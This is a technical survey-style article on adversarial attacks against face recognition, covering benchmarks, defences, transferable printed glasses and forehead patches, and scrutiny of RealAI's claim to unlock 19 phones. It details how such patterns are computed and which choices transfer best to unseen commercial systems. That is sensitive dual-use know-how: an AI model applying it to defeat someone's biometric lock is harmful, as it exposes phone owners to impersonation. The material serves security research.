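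But the accuracy scores are so close together that any relationship with robustness would be hard to see. The standard test on that collection uses 6,000 pairs, so the difference between MobileNet's 99.4 per cent and ArcFace's 99.5 is about six pairs. A harder test, or a comparison at the much stricter thresholds that phones need, might separate the models better and could reveal some link. Either way, a buyer can't infer robustness from an accuracy score above 99 per cent.

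The other main conclusion was that a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, affects its robustness more than its loss function does. The loss function is the quantity that training minimises, and the best-known ones for faces differ only in detail. If θ is the angle between an embedding and the direction that represents the right person, ArcFace replaces cos θ with cos(θ + m) during training and CosFace replaces it with cos θ − m. In both, the margin m makes the training task harder, so that embeddings of the same person end up closer together.

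The benchmark's figures support this conclusion for dodging but not for impersonation. They come from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches directly for the smallest successful perturbation, measured here by the ℓ2 norm. For dodging, the minimum perturbation varied more between architectures than between loss functions, but for impersonation the reverse was true. Since unlocking another person's phone requires impersonation, a phone maker who relied on the general conclusion might neglect the loss function, which matters more in this case.

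The poor results for small networks may not mean that phones are easy to fool. Manufacturers have good reason to use compact models, because phones run face recognition on their own chips, but they seldom say which network they use. The minimum perturbations also come from white-box attacks, which require the network's parameters. An attacker with a stolen phone has to rely on patterns transferring from a substitute network, and a small network that is easy to fool in a white-box attack could still differ enough from the substitute that most of those patterns fail.

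### Defences and what they cost

The nine defended models use two kinds of protection. One is input transformation, which alters the picture before recognition, for example by JPEG compression or random resizing, to try to destroy the attacker's fine adjustments. Models with this protection still had an accuracy of about 99.6 per cent in normal use. But an attacker who knows or guesses the transformation can account for it when computing the attack.

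Adversarial training changes the model itself. The training program attacks the model continually and teaches it to identify the attacked pictures correctly. With w for the model's parameters, r for the attacker's change and y for the right identity, it solves

minimise over w:  E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_w(x + r), y) ]

The inner maximum is the worst picture the attacker can produce within the limit, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to cope with it. RobFR includes models trained in this way and others trained with a variant, TRADES, which separates the two aims:

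loss(f_w(x), y) + β · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of difference(f_w(x), f_w(x + r))

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary photographs. The second penalises the model if a small change to a photograph alters its output, and the weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

Adversarial training improved robustness the most, but accuracy fell to between 85 and 91 per cent, or one mistake in every 7 to 11 pairs, compared with one in 250 for the input transformations. A plausible reason is that the small details that help distinguish similar people are also ones an attacker can alter, so a model that learns to ignore them mixes up more people. Such a model would be unusable in a phone because, to keep strangers out at Android's rate of 1 in 50,000, it would have to reject its owner far too often.

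Later work confirms the gain against the kind of attack these models trained on. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) retested RobFR's adversarially trained models with ZOO, a query attack that estimates the gradient from the scores a system returns. ZOO succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. But the paper also introduces an attack that generates an entirely different face instead of slightly altering an existing one, and leaves a defence against this attack to future work.

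According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026), adversarial training still reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, although newer variants reduce it less.

### Microsoft's service

The group did not have the commercial services' parameters, so it attacked them with pictures computed on other models. These attacks reached success rates of 76.7 per cent for dodging and 65.0 per cent for impersonation against Microsoft's service. This is the benchmark's most important result for phones, because it shows that patterns can transfer to a commercial system whose design the attacker does not know. The group's earlier attack on Tencent's service used up to 10,000 queries per pair of faces, whereas a transferred picture needs only one upload.

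The attacker still had two advantages that a thief lacks: the pictures needed no printing, and the changes could cover the whole face.

### Why these scores do not cover glasses

RobFR does not score wearable patches, and its results can't be used to judge them, because a patch changes fewer colour values but can change each one far more. The 112-by-112 crop contains 37,632 colour values. An invisible attack that moves each of them by 4 on the 0-to-255 scale has an ℓ2 size of 4 × √37,632, or about 776. Glasses that cover 6.5 per cent of the crop affect only about 2,446 values. If they change those values by an average of 100, which is 25 times the change in the invisible attack, the ℓ2 size is at least 100 × √2,446, or about 4,950, more than six times as large.

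A model that resists every change of 4 per value may still be fooled by glasses. Weakness against whole-image changes doesn't mean that glasses will fool a model either, because the frame leaves more than nine-tenths of the picture unchanged.

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did include wearable objects in a similar evaluation. Patterned face masks were usually more potent than the other attacks, even against adversarially trained models. This is unsurprising, since a mask covers far more of the face than glasses do, but it shows that training against small changes gives limited protection against large local ones. ArcFace tended to be more robust than the other models. That fits the view that the choice of model matters, but it can't settle whether architecture or loss function matters more, because ArcFace is the name of both a loss function and the networks trained with it.

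Neither benchmark fully reproduces what happens to a printed frame on a moving head. The Tsinghua group later addressed this gap with a 3D simulation framework for patches.

### Test suites from 2025

Running such a benchmark takes expertise and a lot of computing, and the white-box parts require the model's parameters. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (2025) describes RobFace, a separate project with a similar name that replaces the attacks with a fixed set of pictures. The developers compute adversarial faces in advance and choose ones that transfer well. A company that has bought a recognition system can then run it on the pictures and count the mistakes without access to the model inside.

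The suite covers eight kinds of change, including glasses and masks. Its scores correlate with those of full attacks at between 0.90 and 0.99, and it runs about 200 times faster. It therefore ranks systems in nearly the right order, but a system with a 10 per cent failure rate on the suite won't necessarily resist 90 per cent of new attacks. Vendors could also train their systems on a fixed test, so the developers checked for overfitting by generating pictures with different random seeds. The glasses exist only in the image files, so the suite doesn't test whether their pattern would still work once printed.

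Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, tested defences against attacks that the competitors had not seen in full. For attacks that required a model, they used ArcFace as a substitute. The final test set, which they kept secret, contained 44,000 dodging attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. Some attacks spread their changes across the image, while others confined them to small patches. Two attacks used no gradient. One corrupted the most significant bits of the pixel values, and the other drew a grid of black lines over the face.

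The table gives attack success rates for three of the four entries in the recognition contest. It omits the fourth, which was nearly a copy of the second. The error column shows how often each system was wrong on unaltered pairs, at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

| Defence | Error without attack | Impersonation, whole image | Impersonation, small patches | Dodging, black grid |
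|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the picture | 4% | 6% | 20% | 71% |
| Restoring it with a neural network | 13% | 11% | 14% | 73% |
| Adversarial training | 39% | 47% | 47% | 54% |

In Tremoço and colleagues' comparison, simple blurring ranked first and adversarial training last, the reverse of RobFR's ranking. But the adversarially trained model was wrong on 39 per cent of ordinary pairs, where guessing would be wrong on 50 per cent, so its result reflects one badly trained model more than the method. Tremoço and colleagues attribute the result partly to implementation details.

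Blurring probably did well because the attackers had not planned for it. An attacker who expects it can add blur to the simulated viewing conditions. Blurring also mainly removes fine detail, and the smooth patterns on the printed glasses have little. The winning system's results also suggest that blurring would be less effective against the glasses, since impersonation with small patches worked three times as often as with changes to the whole image.

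A parallel contest asked for software that recognises an attack and rejects the picture. The winner missed 0.2 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of ordinary pictures. Detection looks less demanding than retraining the recognition model, but every entry had trouble with the black grid, and one detector that did well on the other attacks was much weaker on this one. The 2026 survey likewise warns that detectors overfit to the attacks they have seen, a weakness that would help an attacker with a new frame design.

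### Corrections and defences from 2026

Parlayıcı and colleagues found that much of the recent research on dodging had moved away from how real systems work. They examined 13 methods for keeping people's online photographs from being recognised. Only one aligned the faces before testing, as RobFR does. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or a rough crop and fed that to the model.

The momentum attack's dodging success fell from 54.8 per cent to 24.3 per cent when the researchers put the same pictures through normal detection, alignment and cropping. The pattern was still inside the crop, but alignment had sampled the face at a different scale, so the fine pattern no longer lined up with the pixels. Moving the sampling grid by half a pixel reduced success by up to 55.5 percentage points. Including alignment in the optimisation recovered most of the loss and raised success by 24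 to 58 points on a commercial system and three models that the program had not used before. Komkov and Petiushko had taken the same precaution with their hat sticker in 2019.

Alignment made no clear difference to the impersonation results, but the thresholds did. Most of the 13 methods used the same four threshold values, which researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. These thresholds should let 1 per cent of strangers through, but on unaligned pictures they let through 2.3 to 5.4 per cent. A threshold that is too loose makes impersonation look easier than it is and dodging look harder. With corrected thresholds, two published impersonation results fell by more than half. Even the intended 1 per cent is 500 times the false acceptance rate that Android permits.

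Some newer defences deal with changes that a limit on pixel values describes badly. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, train models on pictures in which a generator has slightly altered the person's age, pose or expression. Mahmood Sharif, who led the work on the 2016 glasses, is a co-author. Their attack, BoundStyle, runs about 9.5 times faster than the strongest earlier one, making it practical to repeat throughout training. The training combines three separate losses for ordinary pictures, edited pictures, and edited pictures with added pixel noise.

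This raised accuracy under BoundStyle by up to 28.6 per cent, compared with at most 6.0 per cent for defences designed for other attacks. Against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training, the improvement was up to 46.3 per cent. However, the experiments tested dodging with digital images and did not include accessories worn in front of a camera.

Shapira and colleagues describe a defence aimed more directly at glasses, called defence through occlusion attack. It places adversarial patches on the training faces so that the model learns to withstand them, but it gave only limited protection against the researchers' own edits of age and pose. Robustness seems to depend on the kind of attack used in training, so a phone maker has to guess which kinds to train against.

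Certified defences try to avoid that guess by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. One common approach relies on a number L that bounds how fast the embedding can move:

‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

If a stranger's embedding is a distance d outside the acceptance region, and L is the model's Lipschitz constant, no change to the image smaller than d / L can get the stranger accepted. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* mentions a face recognition model with a guarantee against such small changes. Glasses change the image by much more than these guarantees cover.

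Other certificates cover patches of a given size. PatchCleanser, for example, masks parts of the image in two rounds, placing the masks so that at least some hide the patch completely, and checks whether the classifier's predictions agree. Researchers developed these methods for general image classification, and Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that certified defences had rarely been applied to face recognition. They suggest that the complexity of the models and the large number of pixels may explain this. Glasses add another difficulty, because a mask big enough to hide the frame also hides the eyes, and the phone would have to recognise its owner from the rest of the face.

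## Printed patches that work on unseen models, 2021

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied patches that rely on transfer from a substitute model, with no queries to the target. The paper was mainly a collaboration between RealAI, Tsinghua and Ant Financial, the company behind the payment service Alipay, and appeared at CVPR that year. RealAI announced its phone demonstration in January 2021, but the paper contains no test on a phone.

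### The problem inside the mask

The attacker holds a substitute model g and a photograph of the target, x_t. With x_s for the attacker's own photograph, M for the mask and p for the pattern, the program solves

minimise over p:  ‖g(x) − g(x_t)‖²,  where x = (1 − M) · x_s + M · p

For dodging, x_t is another photograph of the attacker, and the program maximises the distance instead. The formula does not include the phone's model.

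The team first adapted the best existing methods for making invisible changes to a whole image. The program follows the gradient with momentum, as in the RobFR benchmark. To avoid relying too much on the substitute model, it also transforms the picture at random before calculating each gradient and then blurs the gradient, which has roughly the same effect as averaging over slightly shifted copies of the picture.

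The tests used 400 pairs of different people from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs, and another 400 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. With ArcFace as the substitute, the patterns for the CelebA-HQ pairs fooled ArcFace for every pair, CosFace for 37 per cent and FaceNet for 27 per cent.

For comparison, the team cut the region inside the glasses mask out of the target's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's face, with no optimisation. These pasted eyes fooled CosFace for 37 per cent of the pairs and FaceNet for 30 per cent. The optimised patches therefore did no better than simple pasting on unseen models.

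### Two signs of overfitting

Xiao and colleagues concluded from two pieces of evidence that the patterns were overfitting, meaning that the program was exploiting peculiarities of the substitute model that other models do not share.

The result depends on the starting image. In the tests above, the program began with the attacker's own face inside the mask and changed it step by step. When it began with the target's face instead, success rose from 37 to 50 per cent on CosFace and from 27 to 34 per cent on FaceNet. Success on ArcFace was 100 per cent either way. If the program may change the pixels freely, both searches cover the same set of possible patterns, so the first could in principle have found the better pattern. It stopped at a worse one because the substitute model's output did not show the difference between them.

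A simpler explanation is that a search starting from the target's face probably keeps some of the target's real features, and real features had already carried over to other models in the test with pasted eyes. The two explanations can both be true, and both suggest that the pattern should look more like a face.

The team also limited how far each colour value could move from its starting point and raised that limit in steps, using 200 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and ArcFace as the substitute model. Success on CosFace and FaceNet rose at first, peaked at a limit of about 40 on the 0-to-255 scale, and then fell. A larger limit only adds options, so a program with access to those two models would never do worse with it. The decline means that the program used the extra freedom to fit ArcFace more closely, which reduced its success on the other models.

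Sharif's team had let the colours on their printed glasses frames change as much as necessary for the pattern to survive printing, but in a transfer attack the same freedom lowers the success rate.

### Searching among generated faces

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues restricted the program to patterns that look like parts of a face. They used a generative model, a neural network that produces realistic pictures of people who do not exist. It computes each picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. Changing the vector changes features of the face, such as the colour of the eyes or the thickness of the eyebrows.

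With h(s) for the face that the generator draws from the latent vector s, the problem becomes

minimise over s:  ‖g((1 − M) · x_s + M · h(s)) − g(x_t)‖²

The program no longer adjusts pixels. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator draws a complete face from the current vector.
2. The program cuts out the part inside the glasses mask and lays it over the attacker's photograph.
3. The substitute model computes the distance between this picture and the target's photograph.
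4. The program calculates how each number in the vector affects that distance, working back through both networks, and adjusts the vector to reduce it.

The team called the method GenAP, for generative adversarial patch. The finished glasses show eyes and brows that belong to neither the attacker nor the target. Combined with the attacker's own nose, mouth and jaw, these features bring the whole face closest to the target in the substitute model's embedding space.

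With ArcFace as the substitute, GenAP fooled CosFace for 58 per cent of the CelebA-HQ pairs and FaceNet for 46 per cent. Pasting in the target's eyes fooled them for only 37 and 30 per cent, which suggests that the generator does more than redraw those eyes. Copying the target's features exactly is not the best solution when the rest of the face belongs to someone else.

### Cars and faces

Any generator restricts the search, so the improvement might have come from the restriction alone. To test this, the team compared three versions of StyleGAN2. One was trained on photographs of faces, one was trained on photographs of cars, and one was untrained, with random parameters. All three produced patterns for the same glasses mask, with ArcFace as the substitute model. The figures are impersonation rates for the CelebA-HQ pairs.

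| Generator | ArcFace (substitute) | CosFace (unseen) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained on cars | 99% | 10% | 11% |
| Trained on faces | 100% | 58% | 46% |

The car generator could produce patterns that fooled ArcFace almost every time, but they seldom worked on the other two models, where they did much worse than the ordinary pixel patterns. Restricting the patterns therefore does not help by itself. Recognition models have all learned to respond to eyes and brows, but they have no common response to fragments of cars, probably because each model's response is an accident of its own training.

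The generator has to stay close to real faces, but the attack weakens if it can produce only a narrow range of them. Patches made with an older face generator, ProGAN, fooled even the substitute model for only 68 per cent of the pairs, and CosFace for 24 per cent. StyleGAN2 accepts latent vectors in several forms, and with the least flexible of the main ones, success on ArcFace fell to 42 per cent.

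The team found a related result in ordinary image classification. It placed a 12-by-12-pixel patch in the centre of small photographs and tried to make classifiers label them as a chosen wrong object. On one unseen classifier, an ordinary pixel pattern succeeded 21 per cent of the time. An unoptimised picture of the chosen object, the counterpart of the pasted eyes, succeeded 12 per cent of the time, and a patch from a generator instructed to draw that object and then optimised succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

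### Results on two commercial services

The digital results most relevant to phones are those against Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, because the team did not have either company's model. The table shows impersonation rates with glasses that existed only in the image files. The last two columns each give the highest rate across the three substitutes and the variants of the method.

| Service and photographs | Pasted eyes | Ordinary patterns | GenAP |
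|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, CelebA-HQ | 24% | 27% | 35% |
| Face++, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 18% | 13% | 21% |
| Aliyun, CelebA-HQ | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Aliyun, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 3% | 2% | 10% |

GenAP was best in every row, but its advantage varied. On Aliyun, its success rate was roughly two or four times that of pasted eyes. On Face++ with the second collection, it succeeded on 85 of 400 pairs, compared with 71 for pasted eyes. Chance could account for much of that gap, because 85 is the best result from six versions of GenAP and pasted eyes had only one version.

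These are percentages of attacker-owner pairs, not of attempts. If the glasses computed for a pair fail because the embedding ends up too far away, trying again with the same pair will seldom help. The 35 per cent therefore does not rise to near certainty over the five tries that a phone allows, as it would if the tries were independent.

The attacker also has to pick a good substitute model without being able to test it on the target. ArcFace and CosFace worked about equally well, but FaceNet was a poor choice. GenAP glasses computed on FaceNet fooled Face++ for only 13 per cent of the CelebA-HQ pairs, about half the rate for pasted eyes. These glasses did worse than pasted eyes in seven of eight comparisons across the four unseen systems and two collections. Yang and colleagues had observed in the RobFR benchmark that attacks computed on FaceNet were the hardest to transfer, and that models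 with similar architectures or loss functions were more vulnerable to each other's attacks. FaceNet differs from the others in both respects. An attacker's chances therefore depend partly on whether the phone's model is similar to a public one.

Dodging was far easier. GenAP glasses hid the wearer from Aliyun for 99 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the collection, and from Face++ for 75 to 80 per cent. The simplest pixel patterns in the same region dodged Face++ less than 1 per cent of the time, so not every disturbance around the eyes was enough.

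Aliyun was thus easier to dodge than the other service but harder to use for impersonation. A stricter threshold would produce both results, because it rejects more altered faces of every kind. Xiao and colleagues do not state the thresholds they applied to the two services, so the difference may be weak evidence about the underlying models.

The team also tried a respirator mask over the lower face. With ArcFace as the substitute model, impersonation of the CelebA-HQ pairs succeeded 49 per cent of the time on CosFace and 30 per cent on FaceNet, compared with 58 and 46 per cent for glasses. Such patterns seem to work better around the eyes.

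### One wearer and three targets

For the physical test, one volunteer wore printed glasses computed on ArcFace to impersonate three people from CelebA-HQ, one man and two women. The team filmed the volunteer from the front, picked 100 random frames for each target, and used CosFace and FaceNet to measure the frames' cosine similarity to the target's photograph.

Xiao and colleagues report the average similarities but no success rates or thresholds. The cosine thresholds from Yang and colleagues' RobFR benchmark are a rough substitute, because both groups chose their thresholds by maximising accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The ordinary patterns in the table are the better kind, which start from the target's face.

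| Unseen model | Target | Ordinary pattern | GenAP | RobFR threshold | Would GenAP pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 1 | 0.168 | 0.272 | 0.247 | Yes |
| CosFace | 2 | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.247 | No |
| CosFace | 3 | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.247 | No |
| FaceNet | 1 | 0.233 | 0.228 | 0.421 | No |
| FaceNet | 2 | −0.039 | 0.246 | 0.421 | No |
| FaceNet | 3 | 0.322 | 0.334 | 0.421 | No |

By this calculation, the average passes in one of the six combinations and for none of the ordinary patterns. The paper also lists a margin of about 0.02 for each average. If these margins are standard deviations and the values follow a bell curve, about 88 of the 100 frames would pass for the first target on CosFace and about 8 for the second. A phone that checks several frames and accepts any match would then sometimes mistake the wearer for the second target too. In the other four combinations, almost no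 frames would pass.

The calculation is rough, because the two teams may have used different copies of the models, and a copy trained on other photographs can have a different threshold. The one pass, on CosFace, is the least certain result, since it exceeds the threshold by only 0.025. The failures on FaceNet seem more certain. *RSTAM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) puts FaceNet's threshold at 0.409, the level at which it wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, and the best FaceNet result is also well below that. The CosFace result would probably fail too at the much stricter thresholds that phones need.

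Three targets are too few to show whether the printing was to blame. The same variant of GenAP had digitally fooled CosFace for 53 per cent of the CelebA-HQ pairs and FaceNet for 41 per cent, so three targets should have yielded one or two passes on each model. But at a rate of 41 per cent, three failures out of three would happen about one time in five even if the printed glasses worked as well as the digital ones. The paper also omits the volunteer's similarity to each target without glasses, so the table does not show how much of each value the pattern contributed.

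The physical test shows that part of the effect remains after a patch is printed and photographed. GenAP gave a higher similarity than the ordinary pattern in five of the six combinations and nearly the same in the sixth.

### Larger tests of the same glasses

*Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes an attack with printed stickers on the face, tested physically 3,300 times on each recognition system. The attack's impersonation rate was 50 per cent lower on average in the physical tests than in the digital ones. The study also retested the glasses generator that Sharif's team published in 2018. Its glasses could impersonate people digitally but failed when worn. The study attributes this to the small area of the frame and to recognition models that had trained on much larger collections of photographs.

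The Tsinghua group and RealAI retested their own GenAP method a year later. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) built 3D models of faces from single photographs and simulated what a camera would see as the light changed or the head turned and tilted by up to 15 degrees. These are the impersonation rates for GenAP glasses computed on ArcFace, using faces from CelebA-HQ.

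| Simulated condition | ArcFace (substitute) | CosFace (unseen) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing light | 99% | 48% | 37% |
| Head turned sideways | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| Head tilted up or down | 86% | 30% | 39% |
| All three combined | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The combination cut success on CosFace to well under half the rate for changing light alone, while FaceNet's rates barely changed. Someone unlocking a phone can hold still and face the camera, so the combined figure for CosFace is too low for that use, but it shows that the patterns have little margin for changes in conditions.

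Five volunteers then wore physical glasses to impersonate one person from Labeled Faces in the Wild. GenAP glasses fooled CosFace in 42 per cent of the pictures with a tilted head, 54 per cent with a turned head and 58 per cent under changing light. These rates look much better than those for the three targets of 2021, but they may not measure transfer, because Yang, Dong and colleagues do not state which model they computed the glasses on. In several of their other experiments they used CosFace itself, and if they used it here too, this was a white-box attack. The single target may also have been easy to impersonate.

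The volunteers' pictures also went through a commercial liveness check, and only 5 per cent of those with GenAP glasses passed. The check apparently rejected live faces because of the printed strip across the eyes. Even glasses that matched the owner half the time would therefore rarely open a system with such a check. The 2022 paper also introduces a patch optimised to keep working as pose and light change, and pictures of that patch passed the check far more often.

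### Pasted eyes on similar faces

Success rates also depend on how much the attacker and the target look alike without glasses. Liu and colleagues, at Nanjing University, used four collections of photographs to compare pasting in the target's eyes with applying a computed pattern. To compute the pattern, their program starts from the target's pasted eye region and adjusts its pixels, shifting, turning and resizing the picture at random in every round. Like the method used for the ordinary patterns of 2021, it uses no generator.

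The FaceNet columns show the share of pairs that FaceNet accepted at the 0.409 threshold. The Face++ columns show the average similarity score that the service returned, on a scale of 0 to 100. All the computed patterns come from a single substitute model.

| Photographs | FaceNet, pasted eyes | FaceNet, computed | Face++, pasted eyes | Face++, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (varied celebrities) | 27% | 64% | 66 | 72 |
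| Labeled Faces in the Wild (varied) | 24% | 59% | 59 | 66 |
| Makeup Transfer (women only) | 86% | 94% | 64 | 71 |
| CASIA-FaceV5 (Asian volunteers, one type of camera) | 92% | 97% | 60 | 72 |

On the two uniform collections, pasting in the target's eyes fooled FaceNet for around nine pairs in ten, and computing a pattern added little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the faces within each collection. FaceNet probably places the members of such a group close together in its embedding space. A threshold that rejects 999 of 1,000 strangers in a mixed collection may then accept far more than one in 1,000 within the group, and a small change to the image would be enough for the rest. The paper does not report how often FaceNet matched unaltered pairs, so readers cannot separate the effect of the pasted eyes from mistakes that FaceNet would have made anyway.

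Face++ did not have this weakness, as its scores for pasted eyes were no higher on the uniform collections. For some open models, however, the success rate can be several times higher when attacker and owner share age, sex and ethnicity than when they are paired at random. Anyone who makes a claim about printed glasses should therefore explain how the testers chose the people.

The physical part of the study used one attacker and one target, whose photograph came from a social network. The printed patterns scored 85 on Face++, 80 on Baidu's service, 75 on Aliyun, 71 on Microsoft's and 64 on Tencent's, but Liu and colleagues did not say which scores would count as a match. The score of 64 would pass at the RobFR benchmark's threshold of 51.23 but fail at the threshold of 90 that Dong and colleagues had chosen for Tencent's service in 2019.

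### Forehead patches and phone screens

The best physical transfer rates since then have been for dodging. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Gaussian patch, a grey rectangle worn on the forehead. One pattern is meant to work for any wearer, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each face.

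The method builds a patch without using gradients. It starts with a blank patch and generates a batch of soft-edged elliptical spots with random positions, sizes and shades. It tries each spot on the patch in turn, uses ArcFace to measure how similar the wearer still looks to their own photographs, and keeps the spot that lowers the similarity most. It repeats this for 10,000 to 20,000 queries, with occasional restarts from a blank patch. All the queries go to the attacker's own copy of ArcFace, so against any other system this is a pure transfer attack.

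Digital tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild compared the patch with two simple alternatives. The figures are dodging rates.

| On the forehead | ArcFace (substitute) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2% | 16% | 29% |
| Another person's forehead | 6% | 68% | 58% |
| Gaussian patch | 81% | 86% | 99% |

The patch worked even better on the unseen models than on the one it was computed for, but the middle row suggests that transferability is only part of the reason. A stranger's forehead, with no computation, was enough to dodge FaceNet 68 per cent of the time. Much of the 86 per cent therefore reflects how easily FaceNet fails to recognise a person whose forehead has changed. ArcFace is less affected by such a change, and nearly all of the patch's success against it comes from the computation.

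Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera and moving their heads naturally, for 60 seconds at a time. The researchers compared each video frame with two large collections of faces, each of which also held ten photographs of every participant, and counted how often the best match was someone else. Across both collections, indoors and outdoors, this happened in 63 to 72 per cent of frames with ArcFace and 92 to 99 per cent with FaceNet. The researchers did not film anyone wearing a plain rectangle or a picture of a stranger's forehead, so the rates from this physical test have no baseline. Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept and say they have not tried the patch on commercial systems.

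Their results support the 2021 finding that patches from a less constrained search can transfer worse. When the program could use colour instead of only shades of grey, dodging success on FaceNet, the unseen model, fell from 86 to 58 per cent. When the two halves of the patch no longer had to mirror each other, it fell to 69 per cent. Success on ArcFace, the substitute model, also dropped, to 70 and 65 per cent respectively, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. With more options and a limited number of queries, the program found worse patterns. But with colour, success fell more than twice as much on FaceNet as on ArcFace.

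In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed the patterns on a smartphone held near the attacker's mouth instead of printing them on paper. They computed the patterns on ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace together, so that the patterns would not depend too heavily on any one model, and tested them on a commercial face recognition camera without knowing how it worked. Five volunteers each tried five patterns five times. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 56 per cent of the trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three earlier methods on the same screen. It still detected a face. According to the researchers, the camera could still recognise the person when the screen was black, white or randomly patterned.

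On a screen, the version without the smoothness requirement succeeded less often, in 48 per cent of the trials. The difference is small, but the more constrained pattern again transferred better. Leonenkova and colleagues had expected smooth patterns to be unnecessary on a screen, since it doesn't have a printer's limitations. They informed the camera's manufacturer of their findings.

Both attacks are for dodging, so neither would open a phone. Impersonation still requires a pattern made for a specific attacker and owner. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists this individual optimisation, along with the need for fabrication and equipment, among the remaining limits of physical attacks. Some later work on impersonation uses 3D prints instead of flat ones. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) reports successes with 3D-printed pieces worn on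 the face against two commercial services, an access-control system and one mobile phone.

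## RealAI's phone demonstration of January 2021

In January 2021, RealAI announced that it had used printed glasses to unlock 19 of the 20 phones it tried. The success rate in the June 2021 paper was far lower. Its glasses fooled a commercial service for at most 35 per cent of attacker-target pairs, even when they were edited into image files.

The account closest to the researchers appeared about two months later in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a national newspaper that belongs to China's state news agency. For that report, *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, 兰 (2021) spoke to members of the RealAI team. Kang's news item of 28 January 2021 gives more detail about the phones. Two BestHub summaries of Chinese blog posts add a few points but are further from the source. *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses* is based on a post by Java Architect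 Essentials, and *How Tsinghua Researchers Unlocked 19 Chinese Smartphones in 15 Minutes* is based on one by 21CTO. All four accounts appear to rest on RealAI's own description of its test, and none mentions an outside observer, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

### The reported procedure

RealAI tested 19 Android phones from the five leading Chinese brands and one iPhone 11. According to Kang, the Android phones ranged from low-end models to flagships, and one had gone on sale the month before. The team enrolled the same person's face on every phone. An algorithm used a photograph of that person to generate a pattern for the area around the eyes. A tester printed the pattern, cut it out, stuck it to a glasses frame and faced each phone wearing the glasses. The glasses unlocked all 19 Android phones but not the iPhone.

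The claim that one photograph of the owner was enough is plausible, because the transfer attacks in the June paper also needed only one picture of the target. Such pictures were cheap. A suspect in a fraud case that 兰 describes paid 30 yuan for a person's high-resolution portrait and identity card details.

But the published methods also need a picture of the wearer, because the pattern has to work with the wearer's nose, mouth and jaw. For their physical tests in 2022, Yang and colleagues photographed five volunteers and made a separate pair of glasses for each. RealAI probably made its glasses for one wearer too, in which case they might have failed on anyone else.

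### Where the accounts differ

The four accounts disagree, or leave gaps, on several points that affect what the test means.

| | 兰 | Kang | BestHub, from Java Architect Essentials | BestHub, from 21CTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The print | Glasses made with an algorithm, for an adversarial example attack | Computed "interference pattern" of the eyes | Computed pattern based on the owner's eye region | The owner's face, especially the eyes |
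| The 15 minutes | All 19 phones, after the tester put the glasses on | All 19 phones | All 19 phones | All 19 phones, each in seconds |
| Enrolled face | Not stated | Not stated | The same on every phone | The same on all 19 |
| Online bank account | Possible with an ID number and other data | The team opened one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

According to Lan, the 15 minutes began when the tester put on the finished glasses and covered all 19 phones, an average of at most 47 seconds each. That excludes the time needed to compute and print the pattern, which none of the accounts gives. In 2016, Sharif's team had needed about four and a half hours on a laptop to compute one frame. A thief would therefore need time to prepare the glasses, before or after the theft, but very little time with the phone once they were ready.

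The print was very probably a computed pattern. Three of the accounts describe one, and 兰 attributes the term "adversarial example attack" to the researchers. The 21CTO version could easily be a misunderstanding, because a pattern that starts from the target's face or comes from a face generator looks like a strip of printed eyes and eyebrows.

The technical explanation in BestHub's Java Architect Essentials summary can't be right as written. It describes an algorithm that maximises the similarity between the pattern and the picture of the victim's eyes, but the pattern most similar to that picture is the picture itself, so there would be nothing to compute. The published attacks instead compare embeddings of whole faces, including the glasses.

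Both BestHub summaries suggest that only one person's face was enrolled on the phones, but it is unclear how many people wore the glasses. Kang refers to "testers" in the plural, though in a general description of the method. BestHub's 21CTO summary mentions further tests with various users and phones but gives no numbers. The simplest reading is that one person wore the glasses and another person's face was enrolled.

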